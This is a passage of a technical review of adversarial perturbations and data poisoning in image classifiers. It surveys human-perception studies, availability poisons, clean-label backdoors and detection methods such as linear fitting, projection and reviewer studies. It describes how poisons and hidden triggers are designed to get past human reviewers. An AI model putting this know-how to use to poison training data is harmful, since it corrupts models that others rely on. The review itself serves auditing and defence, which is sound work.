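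An overlapping team removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted. Participants had to pick the version that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions might show the same omelette, the visible content could not decide the answer. The limits were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and almost 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

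- In one, both pictures showed the class in question, such as a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident of "cat" and the other made them less confident. People favoured the first by 3 to 5 percentage points over the 50% expected by chance.
- In another, a perturbation towards a different class competed with a mirror image of itself, flipped left to right. The bias towards the unflipped version was 5 to 7 points.
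- In the last, the two perturbations aimed at different classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and the question switched between those classes. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

Each design has a weakness. A perturbation that makes a cat more catlike to a network may just sharpen the picture. Flipping a perturbation can change how visible it is, and in a separate check people found the unflipped versions more distorted, although this did not explain their choices. The last design avoids both problems, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question. Its drawback is that people were asked strange questions, such as which omelette looks more like a cat. Together, the experiments make a good case that the effect is real.

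The effect is also very small. In the last design, at 2 steps, people chose the attacker's class 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. An inspector with a 52% success rate would need about 2,500 judgments for the result to be two standard errors above chance. The inspector would also need a second version of the picture and have to know which class to ask about. When people classified single pictures in the ordinary way, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

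Some networks produce perturbations that people find more convincing. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. When both kinds perturbed the same photograph towards the same class, people more often chose the self-attention version as looking more like that class. The self-attention perturbations followed the photograph's edges more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

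### Averaging until an object appears

A perturbation may contain a recognisable shape that people don't see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons. First, a network's gradients are noisy, which makes the perturbation noisy too. Second, each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object, so its perturbation changes only those. The noise and the missing features should differ between networks, so averaging perturbations of one picture from many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing features.

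They downloaded 270 image classifiers and made ten copies of each picture, with a little random noise added to each copy. They then attacked every classifier with every copy and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations:

V(x) = (1 / mn) · sum over i and j of Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here x is the picture, m = 270 is the number of classifiers, n = 10 is the number of copies, Nᵢⱼ is the added noise, and Vᵢ is the perturbation found by attacking classifier i. If the unwanted noise in the 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would shrink it by a factor of √2,700, or about 52, while any pattern they all shared would keep its full strength. The real reduction must be smaller, since ten perturbations came from each classifier.

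Menn and colleagues did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes. They showed people the averaged perturbations alone, rescaled to be visible, and asked them to choose from the 20 class names. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. Excluding the best and worst scorer in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

They did not repeat the test with perturbations from a single network, so it is unknown how much averaging helps human viewers. In place of people, they used VGG-16, a classifier that was not among the 270. It correctly classified 5.5% of the single-network perturbations, about chance, and 56.0% of the averaged ones.

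The correct answer in this test was the object in the original photograph. In an untargeted attack, which only tries to make the classifier wrong, the average perturbation looks like a negative of that object. Adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. In their leading example, the average perturbation for a tree frog was plainly frog-shaped, and adding it made a network classify the photograph as an African chameleon. A viewer who recognizes the frog learns what the original photograph showed, but not which wrong class the network will choose.

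A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, can produce what they call the generation effect, where features of that class appear in the image. When they targeted the class "cock" with a picture of a hen, the comb grew larger and redder and the feathers brighter. A Siamese cat targeted toward "tiger" got orange fur and clearer stripes. This effect is much closer to what an auditor wants to see, but it is subtler than masking and depends on the two classes being similar. There are many ways to make a car look slightly more like a snake, and different networks find different ones, so the changes tend to cancel out when averaged.

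Averaged perturbations fooled classifiers more often than perturbations from a single network. Menn and colleagues rescaled each perturbation so that it changed every pixel value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 steps out of 255. Four test classifiers correctly classified 81.8% of the clean photographs. Perturbations from one network reduced this to 63.3%, and averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2%.

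To find out whether the recognisable part was responsible, they used hand-drawn outlines to split each averaged perturbation into an object part and a background part. Applying only the object part reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method. Applying only the background part left it between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was the larger area. This contour test is good evidence that changes to the object cause most of the drop in accuracy, but weaker evidence that the recognisable shape does, because everything inside the outline counted as recognisable, including any remaining noise.

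Comparing attack methods gives better evidence for a shared pattern. Within the objects' outlines, single-network perturbations made by three different methods had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31, which rose to 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging. Attacks that search by trial and error, without gradients, also produced the negative image of the object.

### Models whose perturbations people can read

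Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to make their networks resist attacks, has a similar effect to averaging. The gradients of the resulting "robust" model often look like parts of objects. Menn and colleagues' explanation is that a small perturbation can raise the loss a lot only if the gradient is large, so training against perturbations favours small gradients. Noise makes the gradient larger without helping the model classify, so training tends to remove it.

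Menn and colleagues argue, but did not test, that the same pressure makes a model use more of the object. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. A simple model that gives them weights of 1 and 0 produces the same output as one that gives each a weight of 0.5. The squared length of the weights is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a penalty on length favours using both pixels. By this reasoning, a network that relied on a few points along a shark's outline would come to use more of the outline, and its gradient would look more like a shark.

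Perturbations from robust models can change what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) describes experiments in which people saw perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. When a robust model's perturbations were designed only to hide the original animal, about 90% of answers no longer named it. When they were designed to make people see a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Answers hardly changed when perturbations of the same size came from an ordinary model, or when a real photograph of the target animal was blended in to the same extent. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

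These changes were larger than those in most attacks. Gaziv and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation to 30, for pictures with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change every value by about 20 steps out of 255. One that changed every value by 8 steps would have a length of about 12.

Even so, the usual limit of 8/255 is sometimes enough to mislead people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was more robust than any before it and collected the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks still fooled it. Three people and GPT-4 then labeled these pictures, and judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class. In 39% of those, or about 280 pictures, most of the human raters made the same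 mistake as the classifier. The raters' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, which people also sometimes misread because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small. The study had only three human raters, all from the research team.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect in a different kind of robust model, one that combines its own answers at several image resolutions. Successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way, though the note gives no count. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) extends the comparison to brain scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Only perturbations from robust models followed the patterns those regions are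 tuned to. Most of the analyses used changes too faint for people to detect in a pilot experiment.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a harder test of whether robust models see as people do, using four robust classifiers. They used an image generator, rather than perturbing photographs, to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance where one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

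The classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches whichever answer a person gives, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others. The participants were not just guessing, since the majority answer among the others predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them about half the time.

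Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with a given participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones did. So a person may read a picture easily and still be wrong about how a robust model will classify it.

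### Trying this on a suspect picture

Menn and colleagues' viewers saw perturbations with the photograph already removed. An auditor who finds a poisoned image, such as the hen in Fowl and colleagues' dataset that an existing classifier labels an ostrich, has no clean copy to subtract from it.

The auditor could attack the suspect picture with 270 classifiers and average the results, but this would not recover what the attacker added. The average would be made of the auditor's own new perturbations, and there is only one sample of the attacker's. An untargeted attack would most likely bring out the shape of a hen, as it would for a clean photograph of a hen.

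An attacker who made the poison with a robust model might leave something easier to read, such as a hint of a long neck. If the hint were strong enough, the picture would look mislabeled, and a reviewer comparing pictures with labels could catch it. An attacker who wants to get past human reviewers therefore has a reason to use an ordinary model, whose perturbations had almost no effect on what Gaziv and colleagues' participants saw.

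Zhou and Firestone's participants guessed how an existing model would label a picture. Nobody in these experiments had to predict the effect of a poison, which would mean predicting what a new model would learn from training on thousands of such pictures, each labeled "hen".

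## What poisoned images teach a model, and how to make the pattern visible

The hen perturbed towards "ostrich" belongs to a poisoned copy of ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fowl and colleagues paired each class with another, perturbed every picture towards the paired class, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on this copy classified 1.45% of clean test photographs correctly, while one trained on the originals classified 66.56% correctly.

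### Real features under the wrong label

According to Fowl and colleagues, the perturbation adds ostrich features to a picture labeled "hen". The new network learns to associate those features with the label "hen", and a clean photograph of an ostrich contains many of them.

Their CIFAR-10 results fit this account. The trained networks confused exactly the classes that the attack had paired, so a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" would call clean cats dogs. One network classified 99.99% of the poisoned pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the perturbations. That is below chance, so it had learned something systematically wrong.

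They then extended the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues by giving each poisoned picture the class predicted by the crafting network, the classifier they had attacked to make the perturbations. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. As a control, they trained a new network on photographs of house numbers labeled by the crafting network, and it reached 30.19%. Copying the crafting network's predictions may therefore explain some of the recovery, but not most of it.

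In another test, they removed every picture of a cat from a relabeled training set. The new network could still recognise clean cats, though it had only seen cat perturbations on pictures of other things. It failed on frogs, because the missing cat pictures had carried the frog perturbations. It tended to classify frogs as trucks, because the pictures of frogs were now labeled "truck". So the network learned from the visible content as well as from the perturbations.

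On ImageNet, poisoning works much better when the attack pairs each class with a specific wrong class. The new network's accuracy fell to 1.45% when Fowl and colleagues chose which wrong class the crafting network should predict, but only to 36.63% when they accepted any wrong class. They suggest that attacks without a chosen class push many pictures into a few classes, so the perturbation is a poor guide to the label and the new network ignores it.

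Robust models produce perturbations that are easier to read, but these make weak poisons. When Fowl and colleagues used a robust model to craft the poisons for CIFAR-10, a new network trained on the poisoned images still reached 81.79% accuracy. This gives a poisoner another reason to use an ordinary model, at least for this kind of attack.

Relabeling the images is not a practical repair, because the auditor would need the crafting network, which was trained on clean data. But an auditor who already has a trusted classifier for the same classes could check whether its predictions differ from the labels in a consistent pattern. The dataset is suspect if the classifier predicts "ostrich" for most of the images labeled "hen", though a single such prediction may be an ordinary mistake.

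### Patterns that stand in for the label

Other poisons contain no ostrich features. An error-minimising perturbation, for example, makes a picture of a hen easier for a network to fit under its correct label. The network can then classify the training pictures correctly without learning much about hens, which leaves it poorly able to recognise them in clean pictures.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what these poisons share with adversarial ones. They used a linear model, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly.

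Yu and colleagues gave the model only the perturbations, each with the label of the picture it came from. The model fitted 100% of them for three kinds of poison and for adversarial perturbations aimed at a chosen class, and 91.5% for adversarial perturbations with no chosen class. The same model fitted only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

They concluded that the perturbations act as shortcuts, much as a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. To test whether linear separability was enough to cause the damage, they generated artificial patterns that were linearly separable but contained nothing from any picture. These worked about as well as the optimised poisons, so a perturbation can ruin a model without depicting anything a person could name.

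Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, showed that a network can come to depend almost entirely on such a pattern. One of their training sets had a faint grid of coloured blocks on every picture, with a different grid for each class. They then added the same grids to clean test pictures. The network was right 99.99% of the time when the grid matched the picture's class and 0.25% of the time when the grid belonged to the next class. With a grid chosen at random, it was right 10.42% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

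They also studied a visible poison, which blurs every picture in a class with the same filter. It cut a network's accuracy to 23.25%. A person looking at one picture would notice the blur but probably blame a poor camera. The damage comes from the link between the type of blur and the label, which people can see only by comparing many pictures. Sharpening the pictures by random amounts and removing their finest detail brought accuracy back to 78.53%, although neither step alone raised it above 38%.

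### A pattern that a linear model cannot find

Poisoning perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to work. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes perturbations that look like complicated textures but follow a simple rule. Neighbouring values have a fixed arithmetic relationship, which is different for each class. A filter that matches one class's relationship outputs zero everywhere on that class's perturbations. A small convolutional network with hand-set parameters used such filters to sort the perturbations into their classes perfectly.

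A linear model gives each pixel position a fixed weight, which doesn't help when the pattern lies in how neighbouring pixels relate. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), by an overlapping team, reports that a linear model fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Yet a network trained on the poisoned pictures scored 13.77% on clean ones.

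*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) helps to explain the poor fit. It compares perturbations from the same class pixel by pixel. The average cosine similarity was 0.0012 for the autoregressive poison, almost the same as for random noise, and 0.7757 for the most uniform poison it measured. Averaging the images in a class would therefore bring out the uniform pattern and wipe out the autoregressive one. The paper suggests that effective perturbations are better described as simple than as linearly separable, and what counts as simple depends on the network. Convolutional networks detect relationships between neighbouring pixels, so they learn an autoregressive pattern easily.

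### What the network still learns about the pictures

A network that fails on clean pictures may still have learned a lot about them. To measure this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a poisoned network, which turns activations into class scores, on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. As a baseline, they did the same with a network whose other layers had random parameters, and it reached 35.97% accuracy.

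Accuracy reached up to 69.99% after training on adversarial poisons, 58.73% on the autoregressive poison, and only 39.56% on error-minimising perturbations. When every image in a class had the same error-minimising pattern, accuracy was 34.09%, slightly lower than with random parameters. These are the best results from any point in training, so they show what a network had learned at some stage, which it may not have kept.

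The adversarial poisons probably did best because they contain real features. A network that has learned to detect an ostrich's features and label them "hen" needs only a new last layer to label them "ostrich". The features learned from these poisons kept becoming more useful during training. With the autoregressive poison, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and then deteriorated.

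This is a way to study a poisoned network, not to rescue one. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a network trained from scratch on 10% of clean CIFAR-10, also 5,000 pictures, reached 82.30% accuracy.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, observed a similar change during training. For about three passes through the data, accuracy rose on both the poisoned training pictures and the clean test pictures. Training accuracy then rose sharply while test accuracy fell. The damage seems to start in the early layers. The rest of the network learned more from poisoned data when they froze early layers taken from a cleanly trained network than when they froze late layers from it.

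Unusually easy training is therefore a warning sign that an auditor can spot without clean images. Zhu and colleagues found that networks reached 100% training accuracy on poisoned data even when the parameter updates were too small for a network to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly.

### Testing a dataset without a clean copy

Developers commonly hold back part of a dataset to test the finished model. This test doesn't reveal an availability poison, because the held-back pictures contain the same pattern as the training pictures. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one network scored 99.99% on held-back poisoned pictures and 10.02% on clean ones. Developers can see the poor performance only if they test with pictures from another source.

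An auditor who has only the suspect pictures and their labels can start by fitting a linear model to them. This is harder than Yu and colleagues' test because the perturbations are now mixed with the pictures. If the model fits far more examples than expected of a linear model on that kind of picture, the pictures contain a simple pattern that predicts the labels.

The next step is to display the model's weights as pictures. On CIFAR-10, each class has 3,072 weights, one per pixel value, which form a 32 × 32 colour picture. If the model was fitted to clean data, these pictures look like blurry versions of the classes, but if the data had one pattern per class, they closely match the patterns. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this method to recover a grid of blocks from one dataset and the single pixel that the poisoner had changed in each class from another. Averaging the images in each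 class also showed these patterns, but less clearly, because the averages still contained the visible objects.

The auditor can then remove what the linear model found. The weights for the ten classes define ten directions in the space of pixel values. A standard calculation called QR decomposition replaces them with ten directions q₁ to q₁₀ that are at right angles to each other, have length 1 and cover the same space. Each picture x becomes

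x − the sum over i of (qᵢ · x) qᵢ

where qᵢ · x measures how much of direction qᵢ the picture contains. This is orthogonal projection. It leaves 3,062 of the 3,072 dimensions untouched, and the auditor trains a new network on the result. If accuracy on a small set of trusted pictures improves sharply, the removed directions were doing harm.

The table shows how this worked on CIFAR-10. It also includes adversarial training, which is slower but doesn't rely on a linear pattern. The last three columns give accuracy on clean test pictures.

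| Training pictures | Share a linear model fits | Ordinary training | After projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.94% | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 100% | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| One changed pixel per class | 100% | 15.35% | 87.94% | 11.77% |
| Error-minimising, different for each picture | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
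| Adversarial | 62.40% | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 53.97% | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

Projection works very well when a whole class shares a pattern, and hardly at all on adversarial and autoregressive poisons. A linear model can fit the adversarial perturbations perfectly on their own, but once they are added to pictures, the variety of the pictures hides them and the weights look much like those from clean data. Seeing the faint shape of a hen in the weights is therefore no evidence that the hen images are clean.

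Projection can also remove useful information. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it removed 100 directions and reduced accuracy on clean data from 74.14% to 26.78%.

Heavy compression is more promising for the poisons that projection misses. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures after saving them as low-quality JPEG files, which discards much of the fine detail. At the lowest quality, accuracy was between 74.64% and 83.35% for eight kinds of poison, including adversarial and autoregressive ones, compared with 83.90% for clean pictures. An auditor with some trusted test pictures could train on the data before and after compression and compare accuracy. Compression slightly lowers accuracy when the data is clean, so a large increase suggests a poison.

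### How often simple networks catch the poison

Zhu and colleagues turned the linear fit into a test that flags a dataset if a simple network fits more than 70% of it. They tried a linear model and a two-layer network on 30 poisoned datasets and three clean ones. The linear model missed six poisoned datasets and the two-layer network missed one. Neither flagged a clean dataset, but three clean datasets are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

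The linear model fitted only 46.96% of the autoregressive poison, but the two-layer network fitted 96.75%. Contrastive poisoning, which was designed for models that learn without labels, was the only poison that neither model fitted well. They fitted 47.49% and 56.87% of it, about the same as for clean pictures.

A second test from Zhu and colleagues did catch contrastive poisoning. They made every picture much darker, trained a deep network on them, and tested it on held-back pictures at normal brightness. Darkening destroys much of the visible content but leaves the added pattern in place. Accuracy was 49.08% for clean data and 81.31% for contrastive poisoning. An auditor would do well to run both tests, because this one missed the class-by-class blur (13.62% accuracy), which the linear model had caught easily.

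A linear network correctly classified 49,963 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures when each class had its own random pattern of changes of 8/255. Zhu and colleagues set the network's weights to the ten patterns instead of training it. An auditor would not have those patterns, but the result shows how strong a faint pattern can be. Multiplying each value in a pattern by itself and adding up the results contributes 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, to the score of the correct class. The other nine patterns are unrelated to it, so their products with it mostly cancel out. A linear model that had to learn its weights from the poisoned pictures also fitted all of them.

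The 70% limit suits the datasets Zhu and colleagues used, but it isn't a general rule. A simple model in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments classified about 90% of clean handwritten digits correctly, so the test would probably flag those as poisoned. The auditor needs to know how well a linear model does on clean pictures of the same kind. Results also vary with the training details, even on the same poison. Zhu and colleagues' linear model fitted over 80% of an adversarially poisoned CIFAR-10, while the one in the table fitted 62.40%, so the test would have missed the poison.

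The auditor should also turn off the random cropping and recolouring that developers often apply during training. When these alterations were strong, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean pictures and 27.28% of pictures with error-minimising perturbations, so an auditor could not use the test to tell them apart.

### Datasets that are only partly poisoned

Tests on a whole dataset weaken as the poison ratio falls. Zhu and colleagues' brightness test still flagged all five poisons they tried at a ratio of 60%, but only two at 40%.

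Availability poisons also do less harm when mixed with clean images. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on 40% of clean CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and that filling the other 60% with poisoned images made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 80% of the images were poisoned. Their explanation is that clean and poisoned images change the network's parameters in nearly unrelated directions, so the poisoned images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones.

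However, an average can hide damage to a single class. When Liu and colleagues poisoned only one class, most of the accuracy loss was in that class, so an auditor should check results class by class. A few dozen targeted poisons would barely affect any of these tests, and finding them requires methods that examine individual examples.

### Newer poisons and image cloaks

Liu and colleagues also built a poison using only a linear model, and it cut a network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 12.77%. They argue that availability poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measured this by the networks' vulnerability to the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed to the nearly linear behaviour of networks.

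With 90% of the training pictures poisoned, an attack limited to 1/255 reduced accuracy from 74.81% to 19.6%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained only on the clean 10% from 68.78% to 48.56%. When half the pictures were poisoned, all eight poisons tested made networks more vulnerable, including the autoregressive poison, even though a linear model cannot fit its perturbations. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a network can be easy to attack for other reasons, such as relying on non-robust features.

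Most of this work concerns classifiers, but Glaze and Nightshade target image generators, which learn from pictures with captions. Artists use these tools to alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze is meant to stop a generator from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to teach it the wrong content for a word. The linear test needs a fixed set of classes, so an auditor would first have to sort the pictures into groups, for example by a word in their captions. It is not yet known whether the test would then detect either tool's changes. LightShed, a tool from 2025, trains a network on examples of altered pictures to detect the changes and remove them.

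## Inspecting the dataset by eye: what people catch and what they miss

Researchers have traditionally treated human inspection as the final defence against poisoned data. For example, Zeng and colleagues cite a widely read survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), which argues that datasets are open to poisoning because nobody supervises them. This implies that a person who looked at the data would catch the poison. Early on, attackers took this possibility seriously and designed poisons to get past a human reviewer.

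### Poisons made to pass a reviewer

The first backdoor attacks stamped a visible patch, the trigger, on a picture and changed its label. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), the first paper to discuss hiding the trigger from people proposed blending it faintly into the whole picture, so that a poisoned image would look the same as a clean one. The poisoned images still had the wrong labels.

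Shafahi and colleagues had in mind a reviewer who labels every picture as it appears to the eye. Such a reviewer would correct any false label, but would also give their altered dog the label "dog", which is just what the attack needs. An attacker could therefore leave the picture on the web and wait for someone to collect it. To make the poison p, they minimised

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β ‖p − b‖²

Here t is the fish, b is the original dog, and f gives the activations just before the final layer. The first part makes the poison's activations match those of the fish. The second part keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the dog, so that it looks like the dog to a human reviewer. A larger β makes this resemblance stronger.

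Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, first tested whether review would catch an ordinary backdoor with false labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to pick out the training images whose labels had the lowest predicted probability. The 300 most suspect images included more than 20 of the 100 poisons, all plainly mislabeled. The poisons made up 0.2% of CIFAR-10, so 300 images chosen at random would have contained fewer than one on average.

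Keeping the labels correct would avoid mislabeled images that a person could notice, but it also made the attack much less effective. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognize an airplane without the trigger, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error. Turner and colleagues solved this by perturbing each airplane image to make it hard for a model to recognize, then adding the trigger. They accepted that an automatic filter might flag these images, but they expected a person checking them to see poor, correctly labeled pictures of airplanes, like many others in the dataset.

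### Forty-eight professional labellers

Zeng and colleagues tested whether poisoned images would fool reviewers. They made 16 datasets, one for each attack. Each had 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they poisoned the same 100 every time so that the attacks were comparable. They recruited 48 people from three data labelling companies and assigned a different three to each dataset. The reviewers viewed images with their labels on a web page and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

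One attack changed only the labels, at random. Ten changed both the image and the label, using patches, blended patterns, warping and other triggers. The remaining five changed only the image, and included Turner and colleagues' method and three versions of an attack called Narcissus. The basic version of Narcissus can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

The professional labellers missed about 8% of the poisons in the label-only attack, 10.8% in the label-and-feature attacks, and over 86% in the feature-only attacks. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisons, so the labellers did only slightly better than chance on feature-only attacks.

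The table shows what this means for a dataset of 1,000 images with 100 poisons if the developer deletes every image a labeller flags. It applies the average false alarm rate to all three types of attack.

| Type of attack | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Poison ratio before | Poison ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 92 | 82 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Label-and-feature | 89 | 82 | 10% | 1.3% |
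| Feature-only | 14 | 82 | 10% | 9.5% |

In the feature-only case, the labeller flags about 96 images, and 14 of them are poisons. Deleting the flagged images leaves 86 poisons among about 904 images, so the poisoned share of the dataset falls only from about 10% to about 9.5%.

The other two results are better, but may still not be good enough. A backdoor can work at poison ratios far below 1%. Many automatic defences also need a small set of images known to be clean, and an obvious way to get one is to have people select the images. Zeng and colleagues found that even slight contamination of this set undermines such defences. One detector caught 99.95% of poisons when its 100 reference images were all clean, but 3.11% when one of them was a poison. By the figures in the table, 100 images approved by a labeller would contain about one poison after a label-only attack and nine or ten after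 a feature-only attack. Zeng and colleagues therefore built an automatic method for selecting clean images.

### How many images an inspector has to view

An auditor who can't look at everything might inspect a random sample, hoping to find at least one poison and then investigate further. If r is the poison ratio and m is the miss rate, the chance that a randomly chosen image is a poison and that the inspector flags it is r(1 − m). The chance of flagging at least one poison among n images is

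1 − (1 − r(1 − m))ⁿ

Suppose the poison ratio is 0.1% and the miss rate is 86%. Each image then has a 0.014% chance of being a poison that the inspector catches. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the inspector has to view about 21,400 images. About 21 of these would be poisons, and the inspector would catch three on average. At a false alarm rate of 9.13%, the inspector would also flag about 1,950 clean images, with no obvious way to tell them from the three poisons.

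The task is more manageable with wrong labels. By the same calculation, an inspector with a miss rate of 8.33% would need to view about 3,270 images and would raise around 300 false alarms. Even an inspector who never missed a poison would need to view about 3,000 images, because poisons are rare.

The formula assumes that the inspector draws images at random from a large dataset and has the same chance of catching each poison, independently of the others. In practice, the inspector's errors are probably correlated. If every poison contains the same faint pattern and the inspector cannot see it, they may miss all of them, however many images they view. An inspector who recognises the pattern once may catch most of the rest. Finding no poisons in a sample is therefore weaker evidence of a clean dataset than the formula implies, particularly when only one person checked it.

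Adding reviewers helps only modestly. If two people inspected the images independently and the auditor removed every image that either flagged, the miss rate would fall from 86% to 74%, and the false alarm rate would rise to about 17%.

### A larger test with better results

Zeng and colleagues used only one dataset, and its images are tiny. They note that people might do better or worse on images with other resolutions and subjects. Their labellers had no clean images to compare against, and only three people inspected each attack.

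In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that built the linear poison, ran a larger test and got a much more favourable result for human inspectors. They applied ten backdoor attacks and ten attacks that produce adversarial examples to images from six datasets, and collected over 30,000 judgments, mostly from computer science students. Some participants saw each image next to its original, some saw three clean images from the same dataset for reference, and some saw no clean images.

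| Clean images available | Altered images flagged, all attacks | Warped images flagged | Images with a square patch flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 28.5% | 98.9% | 5.23% |
| Three others from the dataset | 62.2% | 17.8% | 99.1% | 12.46% |
| None | 67.9% | 32.6% | 98.6% | 23.70% |

Participants shown no reference images caught more attacks than those shown three, which surprised Liu and colleagues. But they also flagged nearly twice as many clean images, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather than more perceptive. The share of altered images flagged exceeded the share of clean images flagged by 50 percentage points with reference images and by 44 without. An auditor who can find trusted images of the same kind should show them to the inspectors.

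The two studies disagree most about clean-label poisons. Liu and colleagues call these highly detectable, with or without reference images. Their participants noticed 70% to 80% of the backdoor images with noise spread over the whole picture. These included images from the hidden-trigger attack, one of the five feature-only attacks that Zeng and colleagues' labellers mostly missed. Its poisons do not show the trigger. The attacker perturbs them until a network represents them like pictures that do contain it, and reveals the trigger only after training.

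Several differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their size, which makes noise easier to see. Their participants judged 20 images rather than 1,000, and only had to decide whether each one looked suspicious. Zeng and colleagues' labellers also had to check the labels, which may have drawn their attention away from the pixels. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most, but enlarging the images is easy to try.

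Participants with three reference images typically took 66 seconds to judge 20 images. At that pace, one person would need about 20 hours to judge the sample of 21,400 images.

### Being told what to look for

Participants in *Hide and Seek* found warped images the hardest to spot. Nguyen and Tran (2021) designed this trigger in *WaNet* on the theory that people are good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture but poor at noticing small changes of shape. They place a 4 × 4 grid of points over the image, shift each point slightly in a random direction, and bend the picture smoothly to fit. They bend every poisoned image the same way, and the model learns to recognise the bend.

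To test whether people would notice the poisoning, Nguyen and Tran made poisoned copies of 25 traffic sign pictures and mixed them with the originals. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them which pictures were genuine. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes a similar test, in which 40 people who had been instructed about the attacks judged 10 poisoned and 10 clean images for each trigger.

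| Trigger | Test | Poisons missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch | Nguyen and Tran | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Second picture blended in | Nguyen and Tran | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Stripes | Nguyen and Tran | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Warping | Nguyen and Tran | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Warping | *Versatile Backdoor Attack* | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Different faint pattern in each image | *Versatile Backdoor Attack* | 33.8% | 34.8% |
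| Realistic added object | *Versatile Backdoor Attack* | 58.5% | 44.0% |

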